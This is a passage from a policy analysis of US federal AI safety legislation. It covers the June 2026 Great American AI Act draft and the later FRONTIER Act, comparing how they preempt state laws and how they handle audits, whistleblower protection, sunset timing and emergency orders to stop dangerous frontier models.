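The override also covers subjects for which the draft has no equivalent rules. Trahan's office acknowledges that it would displace California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The federal disclosure rules would apply only to frontier developers, so other companies would have no such duty. The override would also displace part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video, and would leave watermarking to voluntary federal standards.

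Child protection is the most contested example. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, said the draft preserved the ability of states and parents to protect children (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Bullock thinks it would almost certainly override a Texas law that bars anyone from developing an AI system with the intent of producing child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office says laws on such material would survive only if they apply generally, and the Texas provision is specifically about developing AI.

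Bullock bases this reading on how courts have treated similar wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, while federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouse operations. By the same reasoning, judges could override a state law that mentions only the public sale of chatbots if a company could obey it only by changing how it trains the model. No existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts' interpretation of it is uncertain. A one-sentence amendment naming the subjects states could no longer regulate would remove most of the doubt.

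The sections on schools, layoffs and research have little to do with safety or preemption, and may have been included to attract votes. Unions might be expected to want layoff notices, but they still opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### Whether officials could enforce the safety terms

The June draft would not satisfy a legislator whose essential term is the power to stop a dangerous release. No official could order a developer to hold back a model because it was dangerous. The nearest substitute is that a developer must comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can ask a court to make it do so. If the developer had promised in its framework not to release a model above a certain danger threshold, a judge could enforce the promise, but the developer would have chosen the threshold.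 The Commerce Department could write rules about such thresholds but would not have to.

A legislator who mainly wants to learn about risks would get more from the draft. The auditors would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would report directly to CAISI. State attorneys general could choose to receive the same reports and could sue developers themselves. Trahan's office presents this as protection against a federal government that declines to act. It is a strength, but if the US Attorney General sues over the same violation, the state's case must wait, and a mild federal settlement might end it.

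Bullock identifies a larger gap in the audits. CAISI could penalise a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it is unclear what would happen if the auditor found the safeguards inadequate. Under the June text, the developer would have to describe the corrective steps it had taken, "if any". Trahan's office told Bullock it might be willing to fix this.

The standard auditors would apply is also looser than it sounds. Safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 2% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the safeguards are acceptable. The people who would suffer the disaster may not be the ones who receive the benefits, and the developer has a strong incentive to overestimate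 the benefits.

One clause on confidentiality could undermine enforcement altogether. It bars any government from regulating an activity using information about it that a company gave CAISI under the centre's list of duties. That list includes reviewing audit results, so a developer could argue that officials may not act on what an audit report reveals, although another clause directs CAISI to refer problems from audits to the Attorney General. The sponsors probably meant the clause to encourage voluntary sharing, and could add a sentence saying so.

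The whistleblower section protects only people who report violations of federal law. State laws already protect them, including the law in California, where most of these employees live. Bullock compares the section unfavourably with a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would also protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger. That broader protection matters because building a dangerous model may be legal.

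Enforcement depends on who runs the Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick, the secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock argues that the legal mechanisms are still worth having for when officials want to use them. That argument is weaker for a law that expires in three years than for a permanent one.

### Three years of preemption, two years of duties

The transparency rules, CAISI's legal basis and the preemption clause would all lapse three years after enactment, but preemption would start before the developers' duties. The sponsors describe no delay before preemption begins, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. For up to 12 months, states could not enforce their own framework rules and the federal rule would not yet bind anyone.

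The audits could start later still. Developers can hire only licensed auditors, so CAISI would first have to write the licensing rules and approve applicants. Even if this took only a year, there would be time for only about four rounds of six-monthly audits, starting in months 12, 18, 24 and 30. If it took two years, there would be time for two. Developers would get three years of preemption either way, so they would have little reason to help CAISI move faster. Incident reporting would start sooner, because CAISI would have six months to set up a reporting system.

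A safer draft would preempt state law on each subject only when the federal duty on that subject takes effect, much as the 2016 chemicals law ties preemption to what the EPA has done. This would give developers a reason to want CAISI properly staffed.

The matching end dates offer limited reassurance. Trahan's office says the sunset would force Congress to stay engaged, but Congress could also do nothing. The states could then enforce their laws again, but would have lost three years in which to improve them. The draft's longest-lasting provision would extend until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without worrying about antitrust law. The public benefits from that too, but companies would keep it after their safety duties had ended.

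### The argument over one national standard

Supporters argue that AI development is a national activity and that fifty sets of rules would slow it down. Houchin warned against regulating the country into falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". At the time, three states had passed similar frontier safety laws, so this argument depends on what other states would do next.

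The argument about capacity is stronger. Bullock expects that serious risks from AI would require federal action, because the federal government has far more expertise and money than any state, and he thinks the government cannot build up the necessary staff in a few months. Auditing shows why federal capacity matters. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Under a federal licensing system, developers would still pay their auditors, but an auditor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe.

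The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft, saying it did not meet "the enormity of the moment". Democrats objected mainly to preemption, according to a newsletter by the law firm Hooper Lundy. Bullock asked in reply which existing bill did, since most earlier federal proposals asked for little more than consultation or voluntary reporting. The reply was fair in July, although the commission could reasonably prefer no federal law to a weak one that suspended stronger state powers. Voters might also have rewarded waiting for a stronger bill. A survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

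Conservatives who defend states' rights, including Blackburn and many Republican governors, had already argued against the 2025 ban on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the new draft as reopening that fight. The sponsors could answer that this override was narrower, lasted three years instead of ten, came with federal rules and gave state attorneys general a role. These differences are real, but they do not resolve the states' rights objection, because states would help enforce federal rules without being able to write their own, and Congress could extend the three years at any time.

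Other Republicans worried that the new duties would inhibit innovation, Hooper Lundy reports, and the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, labour and civil society groups opposed the draft. This left the sponsors with no organised group ready to fight for the bill, though opposition from every side can also mean that a compromise is fair. Neither sponsor held a leadership post on the committee that would consider the bill, and many observers doubted that it would pass, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a law firm summary.

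Bullock considered the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had publicly introduced, but thought its broad override would make it do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged. Bullock proposed narrowing the override, adding a clear penalty for ignoring auditors and protecting more whistleblowers. Bullock also feared that passing the draft would lock in the safety rules of 2026 indefinitely, since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. The three-year limit weakens that argument unless one expects Congress to keep renewing the override, which is quite possible if developers lobby for it.

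### What the FRONTIER Act changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the core of the June draft's safety rules and drops the sections on schools, jobs and research. The same six representatives introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| Term | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Who gains from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects closed to states | All rules specifically on model development | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | States |
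| Length of the override | Three years | No end date | Developers |
| Length of the safety duties | Three years | No end date | Public |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders | Government |
| Other federal orders to stop a model | No limit | Barred if the reason is imminent catastrophic risk | Developers |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Government |
| Whistleblower protection | Narrow | None, but state laws survive | Mixed |
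| Money for the federal agency | $100 million a year authorised | None authorised | Nobody who wants the law to work |

The emergency power is the most important addition. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A developer could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Until the order became final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could also lead to up to ten years in prison.

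This supplies much of the essential term the June draft lacked. It is still weaker than mandatory testing, because the Secretary needs evidence of danger and no developer has to submit a model for a government test first. Most of the evidence would come from incident reports and auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, which partly closes the gap Bullock found. A developer could still ignore an auditor's advice about a serious but not imminent danger.

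Developers have reason to worry about the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. The Secretary could therefore act as soon as that chance exists, even if the disaster is years away.

In exchange, developers would get a fixed procedure. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A developer with Anthropic's experience in June might value this more than relief from state reporting rules. The protection is incomplete, since officials could cite a different reason for restricting a model.

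The bill also redefines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a young company that spends heavily before it earns much is less likely to be exempt. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Only very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need a licensed auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation, which meets Sacks's objection to a fixed threshold, but they could not lower them to cover smaller developers that learn to build dangerous models cheaply.

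The narrower override comes close to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock wanted. It spares state rules on child protection, AI use and whistleblowers, but not tougher versions of the rules that Congress is copying. A state could no longer require a fuller risk report or a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and because the clause never expires, it would still need Congress's permission to do so in ten years. The Commerce Department must review its minimum requirements for frameworks every year, so the federal standard could rise or fall without a new law.

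The timing is worse than in the June draft. Preemption would take effect without delay, while the duty to hire a licensed auditor begins a year after the department first licenses one with capacity to do the work. If the department never licenses one, that duty never begins, though the ordinary compliance audits would still start within a year. The bill lets the department charge fees for registering developers but provides no money for the licensing system. A Secretary who disliked the law could leave that system unfunded, and developers would still keep preemption permanently.

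### The bills on the table in December

The FRONTIER Act had not moved beyond its referral to two House committees by early September, when the Senate talks were still under way. By December it was one of the three bills that, according to Hashim and colleagues, would leave stronger state laws alone. The July text of FRONTIER only partly fits that description. California could still ban the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. But it could not pass a stricter reporting rule unless the sponsors have since rewritten the preemption clause.

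The clause is also ambiguous about existing state laws. It blocks state rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers without defining the baseline for "new." SB 53 survives if the baseline is the date of enactment, but if it is the federal law itself, only the parts of SB 53 that go beyond that law would fall. Both readings are defensible, and legislators on both sides should want to know which one they are voting for.

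The SAFE AI Act and MONITOR favor the government much more. They require tests or approval before release and let states pass stricter laws, so their closest match in the worked example is mandatory testing and incident reporting with no preemption, which scores +9 for the government and −5 for the developer. Developers would accept that package only if they thought the chance of a harsher law was above five in six. Congress does not need their agreement, but Trump could veto either bill, and companies that expect to lose 5 points will lobby hard for a veto.

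Bills die with the old Congress in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to choose their terms again. FRONTIER's narrow override is the smallest concession they could add to a testing bill, because it displaces state law only on subjects where the federal law also imposes a duty. Negotiators who borrow it should start the override when the federal duty begins, end it if the agency loses its funding, and let states keep any reporting rule stricter than the federal one. That last change would leave developers without a fully uniform standard, so officials may have to give it up in exchange for the testing power, which would be a sensible trade.
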